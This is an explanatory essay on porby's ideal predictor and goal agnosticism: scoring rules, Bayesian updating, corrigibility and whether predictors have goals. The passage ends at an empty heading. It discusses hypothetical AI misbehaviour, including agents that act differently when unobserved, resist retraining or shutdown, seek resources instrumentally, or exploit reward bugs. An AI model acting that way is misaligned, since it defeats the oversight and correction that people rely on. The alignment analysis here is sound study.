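# The ideal predictor in AI alignment and its relation to Solomonoff induction

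## Background: how a system is trained and scored as a predictor

In AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, an ideal predictor is an imagined AI system that only predicts. It uses its input to narrow down what could come next, and it has no preferences about the world outside its own output. The alignment writer porby developed the idea in a series of posts in 2023, mainly as an example of a system that could be very capable without pursuing any goal in the world, unlike the systems that much of the alignment literature discusses. The idea grew out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers first train them to predict text. It also resembles Solomonoff induction, an older mathematical ideal that predicts a sequence by weighing every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

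### Scoring a prediction

A sequence is an ordered list of symbols from a fixed set, such as letters, chess moves or daily weather reports. For a language model, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the set typically holds tens of thousands of them. A predictor takes the sequence so far and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-symbol distribution. The probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol in turn, so a system that predicts one token at a time also implicitly assigns probabilities to whole texts.

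A predictor gives a probability distribution over the next symbol, and log loss scores that prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred, −log p(x). With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a symbol given probability 1/2, two bits for probability 1/4, and infinite for probability 0. The loss over a sequence is the sum of the losses on its symbols.

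Suppose that after the words "The boat drifted towards the", the next word is "shore" half of the time, "rocks" a quarter of the time and "pier" a quarter of the time. Three predictors would fare as follows, in bits:

| Probabilities given to shore, rocks, pier | Loss on "shore" | Loss on "rocks" | Loss on "pier" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (the truth) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
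| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 3.34 |

The overconfident predictor in the last row has the lowest loss of the three when "shore" comes up, which is half of the time. Its average loss is still by far the worst, because its loss is more than six bits whenever another word comes up.

That the truth comes out best here is no accident of the numbers. Write q(x) for the true probability of a symbol and p(x) for the predicted one. The average loss then splits into two parts:

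−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable it is. It does not contain p, so no predictor can reduce it; in the boat example it is 1.5 bits. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the prediction from the truth, which is the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q. It is 0.25 bits in the second row of the table and 1.84 in the third. The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. (To prove this, note that the natural logarithm of z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = p/q and averaging over q shows that the average of log(p/q) is at most zero, and is zero only if p and q agree.) Predicting the true probabilities is therefore the only way to achieve the lowest expected loss.

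Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that under such a rule a forecaster who believes Q has no incentive to announce anything else. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the score were the probability that the forecaster had put on what happened, the honest prediction in the boat example would earn 0.375 on average, while a false claim to be certain of "shore" would earn 0.5. The theory comes from weather forecasting, where Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept. According to the lecture notes *Evaluation*,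 log loss is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

The result also covers predictions made from an input. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that the average loss over inputs is lowest only if the predictor returns the true conditional distribution "almost surely", meaning that it may go wrong only on a set of inputs whose total probability is zero. On inputs that never occur, a predictor can therefore return anything without affecting its score. The theorem also identifies only the best predictor, and two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect predictors differently, even with unlimited data.

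The derivation also assumes that q stays fixed as p varies. If announcing a forecast changes the outcome, as publishing a forecast of a bank run may do, there is no fixed q to report and the derivation fails.

### Updating on evidence

A predictor seldom starts with the true probabilities. Bayesian updating, the standard way to learn about them from evidence, reweights a list of hypotheses.

A coin is either fair or biased to land heads three times in four, and a predictor gives each hypothesis a starting weight of one half. Its predicted chance of heads is the weighted average, 0.625. When the coin lands heads, the predictor multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to heads, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The weight on the fair coin drops to 0.4 and the weight on the biased coin rises to 0.6. After three heads in a row the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77,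 and a tail on the next throw moves them back to about 0.37 and 0.63.

Because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, a Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to its starting weight times 2 to the power of minus its total log loss so far, in bits. Each extra bit of loss halves a hypothesis's weight relative to its rivals, so the hypotheses with the lowest losses come to dominate the next prediction.

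We can also picture this operation, called conditioning, as starting with every possible sequence and its probability, removing the sequences that do not begin with the input, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the input opens with a list of flour, butter and eggs, most of the remaining probability is on recipes. In an October 2023 *FAQ*, porby suggests thinking of large language models as approximations of Bayesian inference over extremely wide distributions. On this view, when a model writes a character's lines in a dialogue, the input narrows its distribution to what that character might say, and each further turn narrows it again. A neural network does not store a list of weighted hypotheses, and how closely its behaviour matches ideal Bayesian inference is an empirical question. Solomonoff induction is exact Bayesian inference over all computable hypotheses.

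### Training on fixed text, generating new text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights (unrelated to the weights of hypotheses above). Developers start with random weights and a huge collection of existing text. Each sentence provides several training examples. From "Rain fell on the harbour", the model must predict "fell" given "Rain", then "on" given "Rain fell", and so on. At each position the model returns a distribution, and the training program computes the log loss on the token that actually follows. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

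Each passage contains only one continuation, so the model is never given a "true distribution" to learn from. But across a large collection, similar openings continue in different ways, and the distribution that minimises the average log loss reflects how often each continuation occurs. Minimising log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a probability distribution to data.

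Suppose the model reads "Rain fell" and puts 90% of its probability on "in". The next training example still begins "Rain fell on", because that is what the training text says. Nobody samples from the model's prediction or adds it to the text, so the model cannot use its predictions to steer towards an easier passage. In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby stresses that every output has a known right answer and that there is no gap between the output and its evaluation. The propriety argument applies in this setting, where the target is the same whatever the model predicts.

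Generation uses the same network differently. The user supplies some opening text, called the prompt, and the model returns a distribution over next tokens. Separate software draws one token at random from that distribution and appends it to the text. The model then takes the lengthened text as input, and the cycle can repeat any number of times, so the model's earlier predictions affect its later inputs. An unlucky early draw can change the direction of the whole text, and the model will continue predicting from there, possibly on text unlike anything in its training data.

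A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Most chatbots people use have also gone through post-training, which may include more prediction on selected examples and usually includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces actions or whole answers, and the training program scores the results. Predicting fixed text guarantees that the model's output has no influence on what it is scored against, but reinforcement learning does not.

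### Goals, and the difference between a model and its training

Asking whether a predictor has goals requires a definition of a goal, and alignment writers usually take theirs from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences between lotteries (gambles over outcomes) satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that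 mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms is called VNM-coherent.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to show what happens when preferences are not transitive. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will keep taking taxis from one city to the next. Coherence in this sense is a narrow property, and as porby notes in *One path to coherence* (2023), it does not mean that an agent's statements agree with one another.

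The axioms also don't restrict what the outcomes are. They may be states of the world, such as who holds how much money, or facts about the agent's own behaviour. One commenter under *Implied "utilities"* found it confusing to apply the words "utility" and "reward" to predictors, because both normally concern states of the world. In reply, porby said that the distinction is not special, since an agent that sees itself as part of the world can have preferences about its own behaviour too. The commenter has a point about how the words are normally used. But if porby is right, finding a utility function that fits a system is no evidence that the system wants anything to happen outside itself.

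Alignment researchers worry more specifically about instrumental behaviour, which is action taken because it helps to bring about something else. Resources, influence and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may seek them. In *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby argues that instrumental behaviour is what makes a system seem like an agent. A program that learns a game by reinforcement and makes thousands of moves before any reward must learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps. For a predictor graded immediately on every output, "the action is the goal", as porby puts it, and the predictor takes no intermediate steps in the outside world.

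A model trained on log loss need not have low log loss as its goal. SGD changes the model to reduce the loss, but the finished model is a function from text to probabilities, and the loss need not appear anywhere inside it. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby compares the situation to natural selection, which favours reproductive success yet produced humans who do not single-mindedly maximise their number of descendants. The optimiser can have something like a preference about the outside world, since it changes the model, even if the model has none.

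A model that scores well on prediction might perform Bayesian inference, or it might *want* to perform Bayesian inference. porby holds that the difference would show in instrumental behaviour. A system that wants to perform inference could try to do as much of it as possible, in the extreme case consuming the universe to do so, while a system that only performs inference would just return its distribution. The *FAQ* concedes that choosing a loss function does not, in general, guarantee that a network will learn matching values.

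Some researchers now aim to design AI systems that separate knowledge from desire. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that the organisation LawZero is developing on the principle that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it. In *One path to coherence*, porby instead starts from ordinary predictive training and asks what a system would be like if it had learned the predictive loss perfectly and nothing else.

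## What an ideal predictor is, and what goal agnostic means

porby's construct has a direct ancestor in *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2022. janus wanted to describe what kind of system a language model such as GPT-3 is, and found that the usual concepts of alignment theory fitted it badly. Early alignment thinkers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had started work before there were any AIs worth aligning, as Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* recounts, so they had to guess what might motivate one. One of their guesses was the agent, an AI with a built-in goal that it pursues without further human intervention. GPT-3 could write the lines of a character with a goal, but given a different prompt it would write the lines of that character's enemy just as readily.

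janus's solution was to separate a rule from the things that develop under it. The laws of physics govern a falling rock and a scheming politician alike, and nobody concludes that physics shares the politician's ambitions. On janus's account, a network trained on prediction is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. A model whose objective is prediction can then simulate agents with any goal at all, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. janus added a condition, though: the description holds only insofar as training has really given the network the objective of predicting.

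Much of porby's work in 2023 concerns what must be true of a network for it to act as the rule and never as one of the characters. *One path to coherence* describes the ideal predictor in June, *Using predictors in corrigible systems* develops it in July, and the *FAQ* defines the wider category of goal agnostic systems in October.

### What the ideal assumes

Across the June and July posts, porby makes five assumptions about the ideal predictor. They are easy to confuse with one another, and some are much stronger than others.

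One condition for an ideal predictor is that the model learned the predictive loss faithfully. A network that didn't can still score well in training by learning some other rule that happens to agree with the loss on the examples it saw.

porby also assumes that the training distribution is "effectively universal", so that no input falls outside what training covered. This closes the gap that proper scoring leaves for inputs that never occur. No real collection of text comes near to covering every input, and porby lists this assumption among the places where reality may fall short.

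The outputs must also carry no systematic bias. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. porby argues that a predictor serving some further goal would have to depart from calibration somewhere. A model with the goal of getting its readers to buy a certain share would have to give "the price will rise" a higher probability than the evidence supports, and anyone who knew the correct distribution could see the difference. If none of the model's predictions are biased, the goal can't be affecting them.

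The fourth assumption is that the predictor acts as the process of updating and does not *want* to predict well. The *FAQ* suggests testing this by checking whether the system makes predictions now that improve its predictions later. A model that wanted to predict well might steer a story towards a nursery rhyme, because the rest of the rhyme is easy to predict. The ideal predictor would include a rhyme only as often as such stories contain one.

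Finally, in some cases the predictor's output could influence the outcome, and several different predictions might each turn out accurate once made. Calibration does not determine which one to give, and porby stipulates that the ideal predictor favours none of them.

The ideal predictor is hypothetical. In a footnote to *One path to coherence*, porby says he is not claiming that training naturally produces one, though he suspects there are ways to get close enough.

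An ideal predictor can still make errors. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* gives a weaker test alongside the strict one. Under the weaker test, the assumption holds if, across all possible input, the predictor's errors contain no goal-seeking bias and its predictions about things it can influence also avoid goal-seeking. A model that gives rain a 40% chance when the evidence supports 55% can pass this test if the error serves no goal. porby sketches a way to check for goal-seeking, in which the model gets the first half of real passages and writes the rest. The real endings and the model's endings are then scored on many different measures of what some agent might want. If the model's endings consistently score higher on one measure, the model may be pursuing it. porby concedes that nobody can test every possible goal this way.

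The advantages of an ideal predictor are clearest for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, which was the subject of the contest porby wrote that post for. A 2015 paper on corrigibility set out five conditions, three of them about a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should not prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not cause anyone to press it. An ideal predictor trivially meets both prohibitions. The button is part of the outside world, the predictor has no preference about it, and any attempt to influence it would show up as bias in the output. But the predictor has no incentive to shut down either, so the software around it has to switch it off, which porby thinks is easy in most uses. The predictor fails the other two conditions because it has no preference about whether a successor it helps design would obey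 shutdown commands, and it does not try to advance its programmers' goals. porby thinks the last failure may be an advantage, since a strong optimiser aimed at a slightly wrong version of those goals would be dangerous.

### The two clauses of goal agnosticism

The *FAQ* defines a goal agnostic system by two clauses, which we can call the rarity clause and the preference clause.

The rarity clause requires a negligible chance that a random sample of the system's behaviour is "a dangerously capable optimizing process with incorrigible preferences over external world states". For scale, porby compares this to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original. A chance of 0.1% would be far too high. He considers a story about a person wondering what to have for lunch harmless. An actual simulated person wondering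 about lunch would raise serious ethical problems and imply an extremely capable system, but it would still not be a runaway optimiser. A simulated genius bent on destroying the world would fit the clause's description.

The preference clause requires that the system "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states". The best description of it must instead be a VNM-coherent agent that values only how it maps inputs to outputs. (How a system can maximise a utility function of that kind is the subject of the next section.)

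An unconditional preference is one that the system has whatever its input is, even if other preferences sometimes outweigh it. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby imagines disliking bread a little and liking garlic a lot. He would choose garlic bread but still dislike bread. He was replying to a commenter who had proposed an AI that is curious about what humans freely choose and feels something like nausea at the thought of experimenting on them. porby ruled it out because it would avoid experimenting on people even when a prompt told it to. That is an unconditional preference about the world, which the clause rules out even when the preference is kind.

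porby treats the preference clause as binary: either one can describe the system as having such preferences or one cannot. The rest comes in degrees. "Negligible" is not a single number, and a system with a few mild or benevolent preferences might be close enough to the ideal to be useful in the same ways. The definition also puts no floor under how hard it must be to find a dangerous behaviour on purpose. porby expects that someone could build a system that satisfies the definition and is still extremely fragile and dangerous to use, though he sees no reason to build one.

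To show why he needs both clauses, porby imagines a machine that contains two programs, with a switch that selects which one runs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output whatever sequence leads to the worst possible outcome. The combined machine has no preference about the world that holds in both switch positions, so it passes the preference clause even though it is obviously dangerous. It fails the rarity clause badly, because setting the switch at random runs DevilBot half of the time.

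porby then asks the reader to think of a language model's prompt as a switch with an enormous number of positions. He suggests 10^500, with DevilBot at only one of them; the figure illustrates the idea and is not an estimate. Text *about* DevilBot doesn't count, since the output has to be the behaviour of DevilBot itself. porby thinks a perfectly benevolent AngelBot would be about as rare, give or take thirty orders of magnitude.

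The argument depends on how one samples prompts, which the definition doesn't specify. People choose prompts to get capable, purposeful behaviour rather than at random, and some will look for the prompts that produce the worst behaviour. The rarity clause therefore describes only what happens by default, and porby acknowledges that goal agnosticism by itself does nothing to stop misuse. One commenter also worried that a system with no preferences would have no preference for checking its plans for irreversible side effects, so it might accidentally cause a disaster. porby agreed, and counted this as accidental misuse by the humans who had failed to build something more careful on top of the predictor.

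### Is the definition circular?

Every ideal predictor is goal agnostic, but porby also allows for goal agnostic systems that predict nothing, such as a rock, though a rock is useless. Some predictors are not goal agnostic, or at least there is no reason to think they are. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* describes a hypothetical model that must find its way through a physical environment, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it may output a probability distribution. Its final output is a prediction, but it has to learn a great deal of instrumental behaviour to produce it.

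A commenter on the *FAQ* asked why porby did not just speak of pure predictors. porby replied that he could have kept his earlier term, "ideal predictor", but would have needed to specify goal agnosticism anyway to explain what "ideal" means. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* likewise calls goal agnosticism the core of the idealised assumption. This looks like a problem, because if an ideal predictor is defined as a goal agnostic predictor, the claim that ideal predictors have no goals in the world is trivially true.

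Strictly, the definitions are not circular. The two clauses define goal agnosticism without mentioning prediction, so we can define that term first and then use it to define an ideal predictor. The real risk is that the construct is trivial, but I think that risk is smaller than porby's remark suggests.

 

Most of the assumptions in porby's definition of an ideal predictor concern accuracy and do not mention goals. If a predictor gives the correct distribution for every possible input, any nudge towards a goal would make its predictions worse, because only one distribution achieves the lowest expected loss. The absence of goal-directed bias therefore follows from accuracy wherever a fixed correct answer exists. Where the prediction can change the outcome, several answers may be equally accurate, so porby adds neutrality as a separate assumption. Neither the argument from accuracy nor the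 added assumption shows that any trained network meets the definition.

### Optimisers with a slot, oracles, tools and simulators

Porby says he is unhappy with the term "goal agnostic", and he rejects the reading it suggests, which is an optimiser that will accept any goal a user gives it. Given the goal "never lose to a human at chess", such an optimiser would search for whatever actions make losing least likely. With unlimited computing power and no other considerations, those actions might include making sure that no human is able to play. An ideal predictor can also produce winning moves if its input implies a game by a superhuman player, but it does so by continuing the record of the game as such a player would.

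While the planner's goal slot is empty, it has no unconditional preferences, so it arguably passes the preference clause of the definition. It fails the rarity clause, because almost any goal in the slot produces an optimiser that acts on the world. A commenter under the *FAQ* proposed a milder case, a tree-search program whose user supplies the function that scores outcomes. porby thought a version of it could qualify as goal agnostic, but only with extra constraints on its parts, because a badly chosen scoring function could go wrong and the program works with states of the world by default. He thinks a strong predictor almost certainly optimises internally to work out the next prediction.

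An oracle is an AI built to answer questions correctly. The ideal predictor instead accurately predicts what comes next, even when that is false. If the input is the opening of a pamphlet arguing that the Earth is flat, the accurate continuation is more of the pamphlet. A tool AI acts only to carry out the task its user sets. The ideal predictor is similarly passive, and given an empty prompt it will generate arbitrary text. But its output can also be the behaviour of an agent, which we don't expect from a calculator or a route planner. *How can LLMs be understood as “simulators”?* makes the same point about simulators in general, which can behave like an agent, an oracle or a tool because they can simulate each of these.

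The concept closest to the ideal predictor is the simulator. *How can LLMs be understood as “simulators”?* describes simulation as representing the state of something and repeatedly applying rules to produce the next state. A language model does this when software keeps feeding its output back to it. The ideal predictor is defined by a single step, from one input to one distribution, so someone could use it once to get the chance of rain without simulating a story or a conversation. It must also meet requirements that a simulator need not. For example, a network that gives happy endings slightly more probability than its data support is still a simulator, but it fails the strict test for an ideal predictor.

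### Drawing the box

Whether something counts as goal agnostic depends on what one includes in the system. When the commenter who proposed the curious AI asked about a thermostat, porby answered that a thermostat as a whole is goal agnostic, though in an uninteresting way, because it has no preferred temperature until somebody sets one. If the system is instead defined as a thermostat set to 72 degrees, it is not goal agnostic, because it acts to bring the room to 72 degrees whatever the starting temperature.

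The same applies to a predictor and its prompt. The predictor may be goal agnostic on its own but not when combined with a prompt describing a ruthless negotiator. porby accepts this, and distinguishes the model level from the trajectory level, which is the text the model generates. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* compares an ideal predictor with an agent trained by reinforcement learning when both output the same covertly dangerous instructions. Following the instructions would be equally disastrous, but porby claims that a careless user is much less likely to get them from the predictor through a single mistake.

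According to the *FAQ*, a predictor trained on one human being is not goal agnostic, even if it has learned exactly what its loss rewards and its outputs contain no bias. Suppose it predicts perfectly what a particular woman would do in every situation. She cares about her children and her income whatever situation she is in, so a system that reproduces her behaviour will act on those preferences too, even if no prompt specifies them. Accuracy guarantees only that the predictor adds no goals to those already in what it predicts.

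The assumption of a universal training distribution matters because it should leave no preference common to everything the predictor does. If a predictor is trained only on a chess player and a go player, the only preferences that can hold across all its behavior are those the two players share. Once the training data also includes more people, computer programs, videos and data from physics experiments, porby expects nothing to remain in common. A predictor trained on all humans would be a borderline case. If every human shares some goal, the predictor might have it too and so fail the strict definition of goal agnostic, though porby says he would accept a goal that literally everyone endorses.

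The breadth of the training data matters even when the data come from another predictor. The *FAQ* considers a new model trained to copy an existing predictor that someone has conditioned to play strong chess. If the training data also include many inputs unrelated to chess, with sensible continuations, porby thinks one can still reasonably call the copy goal agnostic. If the data include only chess, nothing in training constrains what the copy does on other inputs. porby still would not expect that copy to become a fanatical chess maximiser, because it learned by imitation, but he has less reason to rule out unwanted preferences.

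### Being goal agnostic and wanting to be

porby extended his distinction between performing inference and wanting to perform it to goal agnosticism itself. A goal agnostic model, he told the same commenter, does not want to be goal agnostic; it simply is, and instrumental behaviour would again be the observable difference. The commenter replied by imagining two agents side by side, one that is goal agnostic and one that wants to be. Both sit still until someone makes a request. Then one complies because it does not mind, and the other complies because it wants to look as if it does not mind. Where, the commenter asked, is the observable difference?

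porby largely gave way. If a model's "wanting" leads it to behave in a goal agnostic way in all circumstances, he answered, then it is goal agnostic, because the definition places no requirement on how a system achieves the behaviour. He had been using "wanting" to imply a preference about the outside world, and on that usage his claim of an observable difference was, as he put it, "pretty much tautological".

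The concession is correct as a reading of the definition, but the commenter's example combines two different desires. An agent that wants to *look* goal agnostic cares about what observers believe, which is an external world state. It therefore has a reason to behave differently when nobody is watching, or when it can safely change the observers' minds by other means. An agent that wants to *be* goal agnostic has a reason to resist being retrained into a system with goals, which a goal agnostic system lacks. In both cases, the agent could behave differently from a goal agnostic system in some situations. If it never would, the desire has no effect on behaviour and porby is entitled to ignore it.

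But nobody can test a system in all circumstances, and a short series of polite requests would not distinguish the commenter's two agents. The concession also weakens one of the benefits porby claims. The *FAQ* argues that researchers who examine a goal agnostic model's internal workings have a chance to understand them, because the model has no motive to disguise them. Two systems can give identical outputs for every input and still differ inside, so a definition that ignores how behaviour comes about cannot support that argument unless "behaviour" includes the internal computation. The ideal predictor supports the argument better, because it is assumed to act as the process of updating and not to want to predict well. That is an assumption about how it produces its outputs, which the definition of goal agnosticism, as porby explained it to the commenter, does not include.

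## In what sense an ideal predictor is an optimiser

In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby describes the ideal predictor as maximising a utility function, and he expects a very capable one to be a strong optimising process. This is compatible with the predictor having no preferences about the world, as we can see by writing the function down and looking at its arguments.

### The utility function

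*One path to coherence* gives the function only in words: it is strictly over the model's own outputs, conditional on its inputs. Log loss suggests a formula. Write x for an input, p for the distribution the predictor returns, and q(y|x) for the true probability that y comes next after x. The utility of returning p on x is then

U(x, p) = Σ q(y|x) log p(y)

where the sum runs over every token y that could come next. This is the expected log score, which is the average log loss with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Since honest prediction minimises the loss, the output with the highest utility for each input is the true conditional distribution.

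The function U has only two arguments, the input and the output. The numbers q(y|x) are part of its definition, and nothing that happens after the predictor returns p can change them. External world states, such as whether a reader acts on the text or somebody switches the machine off, do not appear in the formula. porby illustrates this with money. An ideal predictor can continue an account of somebody getting rich and an account of somebody losing everything. An observer looking for its attitude to wealth would find only contradictions, although the predictor does the same thing in both cases as measured by U.

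This would no longer hold if the utility were V = log p(Y), where Y is whatever actually happens next. U and V have the same average on fixed text, so we cannot tell which one a predictor maximises by scoring it on such text. But V depends on what happens in the world, so a predictor could also raise it by making Y easier to predict. A weather forecaster who maximised V over a whole career would move to a desert, where "dry tomorrow" is nearly always right. When porby stipulates that the ideal predictor does not *want* to predict well, he is in effect choosing U over V.

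Even U could encourage steering if an agent added it up over many inputs. Its highest attainable value is zero when only one continuation is possible, but −1 bit before a fair coin toss. An agent that maximised the total and could influence which inputs it received would therefore steer towards predictable ones. The ideal predictor takes each input as given and returns the best output for it. Subtracting the highest attainable value for each input from U leaves minus the KL divergence, which has a maximum of zero on every input. Steering then gains nothing even for an agent that adds up its scores, yet the best output for each input stays the same. Since the ideal predictor never chooses between inputs, its behaviour fits both functions equally well, so neither is its one "real" utility function.

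### Broad, dense and shallow

porby's description of such utilities is in the title of *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*. The function is broad because it covers every input, and dense because every output gets a score of its own, with no unscored steps in between. By shallow, porby means that the score depends on the output alone and not on anything it leads to. The system has everything it values as soon as it has answered.

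The *FAQ* illustrates density with a simulated two-legged figure learning to cross a field. Under one scheme, the figure earns 100 points if it gets far enough at any time in the episode, and nothing otherwise. It could flop along like a fish, or exploit a simulator bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7, and still earn the 100 points. Under the other scheme, each action's score depends on how closely it matches recorded human movement, how much energy it uses, which parts of the body touch the ground and how much progress it makes. A figure trained this way should move recognisably like a person, because far fewer ways of moving score well.

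Adding intermediate scores of this kind is called reward shaping. In the comments under *Implied “utilities”*, porby argues that designers could keep shaping a reward until every possible output had its own informative score, at which point reinforcement learning would adjust a model in much the same way as predictive training does. He therefore sees the difference between a predictor and a conventional goal-seeking agent as one of degree. At the agent's end of the spectrum, the utility function specifies a tiny target in a huge space of states and actions but not how to reach it. At the predictor's end, it specifies the output for every input.

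In a footnote to the post, porby concedes that somebody could write a dense utility function that prescribes, for each input, exactly what a ruthless target-seeker would do. porby assumes that the designer has chosen a different one. So density alone does not prevent such behaviour, which depends on which outputs the function favours.

porby also claims that such a system has "no greater coherence" to reach. He is answering a common worry in alignment, that an agent with muddled preferences will tidy them up as it becomes more capable and end up pursuing a single goal with full force. The ideal predictor has nothing to tidy. On every input it already does as well as possible by its own utility function, and neither modifying itself nor changing its surroundings would improve the result. It looks incoherent only to someone who expects its outputs to reveal consistent preferences about the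 world.

This argument applies to a predictor that has reached the ideal. A trained network that falls just short of it may still have inconsistencies, and there is more than one way to resolve them.

### Scoring each token or the whole episode

Whether a predictor gains by steering depends on how its predictions are scored, and a two-token text shows why. Suppose the first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second token is always the same after A, but is decided by a fair coin toss after B. An honest predictor loses one bit on the first token. On the second, it loses nothing after A and one bit after B, an average of half a bit, so its total expected loss is 1.5 bits.

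Suppose the predictor raises the probability of A to 0.9 because A leads to text that is easier to predict, but still gives the true probabilities for the second token. On fixed text, A still comes up half of the time. The loss on the first token is 0.15 bits when A comes up and 3.32 bits when it does not, for an average of 1.74. The average loss on the second token stays at 0.5 bits, because the bias does not change the text. The total therefore rises from 1.5 to 2.24 bits.

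Suppose instead that the predictor's own samples become the text, and that a program scores the predictor on its total loss over the episode. A now comes up nine times in ten, so the average loss on the first token is 0.47 bits. Only one text in ten reaches the coin toss, so the second token adds 0.1 bits on average. The total falls from 1.5 to 0.57 bits, and giving A a probability of 1 would reduce it to zero.

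This second arrangement differs from fixed text in two ways. The predictor is scored against tokens it generated itself, and the score for its first prediction also depends on how easy the second token is to predict. We can isolate the second effect with a grader who scores each prediction against a freshly drawn genuine token but still adds the predictor's own sample to the text. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 now gives a total of 1.84 bits, which is worse than honest prediction. A smaller bias is better than honesty, and the total is lowest, at 1.42 bits, when the predictor gives A a probability of about 0.66. If the grader scored the first prediction on the first token alone, honest prediction would again give the lowest score.

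Scoring a total is harmless on fixed text, because the losses at different positions don't affect one another and honest prediction minimises each of them. Steering towards easier text pays when an output can change later inputs and the score gives the earlier output credit for the result. (A predictor that writes its own answer key has a further incentive to be overconfident, even if it gets no credit for later tokens.)

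porby relies on this in the *FAQ* when he explains why predictive training should not produce a desire to predict well. The only way a language model can make later predictions easier is to bias an earlier one. In training on fixed text, that bias raises the loss immediately and no later gain offsets it. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning that gives points for the number of correct predictions in a whole episode, which leaves room for such a desire to develop.

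One complication comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. What a transformer computes at one position is available at later positions, so training can favour computing something at token 32 that helps only to predict token 64. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* acknowledges that this might make the prediction at token 32 slightly worse. porby doubts that it matters much, because the resulting errors do not appear to be biased towards any goal, but he accepts that more detailed testing could show otherwise.

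### The objection that any behaviour maximises something

We can construct a utility function that any given behaviour maximises by assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that only twitches, which still maximises a utility function that ranks each twitch above every other move.

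The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue against the idea that a coherent agent must be pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

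Shah's conclusion fits porby's view up to a point, since it allows a predictor to be coherent without pursuing anything in the world. But it may also make porby's description empty. A chess program that tries to win also has a utility function over outputs, which lists every position and gives the highest value to the move the program makes there. The list doesn't mention winning, so if having such a function is enough to count as free of goals, the chess program seems as free of them as the ideal predictor.

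porby accepts the objection in the *FAQ* and reverses the test. It proves nothing that *some* description of a system leaves out the world, because the preference clause rules out any system that one *can* describe as having unconditional preferences about it. The chess program fails, because "it prefers positions in which it wins" describes it very well. porby also applies the test to himself. Someone could write down a function from his situations to his actions, but he would still have preferences about the world, so he is not goal agnostic.

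Taken literally, no system would pass the reversed test either. A predictor's output appears on a screen, which is part of the world, so we could define a utility function that gives the highest value to the world histories in which the screen shows exactly what the predictor would output. Formally, that is a preference about an external world state. A footnote to the *FAQ* excludes such cases by requiring the conditional utility function to be one of the simplest ways to describe the system. The function about screens contains the predictor's entire mapping from inputs to outputs plus some facts about screens, so it is never simpler than the mapping alone. By contrast, "it prefers to win" describes the chess program far more briefly than a list of its moves would.

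Suppose a model mentions the same brand of tea in recipes, obituaries and legal contracts. A complete list of its inputs and outputs would cover this behaviour, but "it favours that brand" is far shorter and also predicts what the model will do on new inputs. We would still need to find out whether the model is optimising for sales of the tea or only for mentions of the brand. Asking it for a story in which the tea poisons somebody might help, because naming the brand there could hurt sales.

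porby's test is informative but not decisive. It requires the best description of a system over all its inputs, and an investigator sees only some of them. It also relies on a notion of simplicity, and which of two descriptions is shorter can depend on the language they are written in. These difficulties matter little for a clear case such as a chess program, but a great deal for a borderline system.

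### Making a preference cycle coherent

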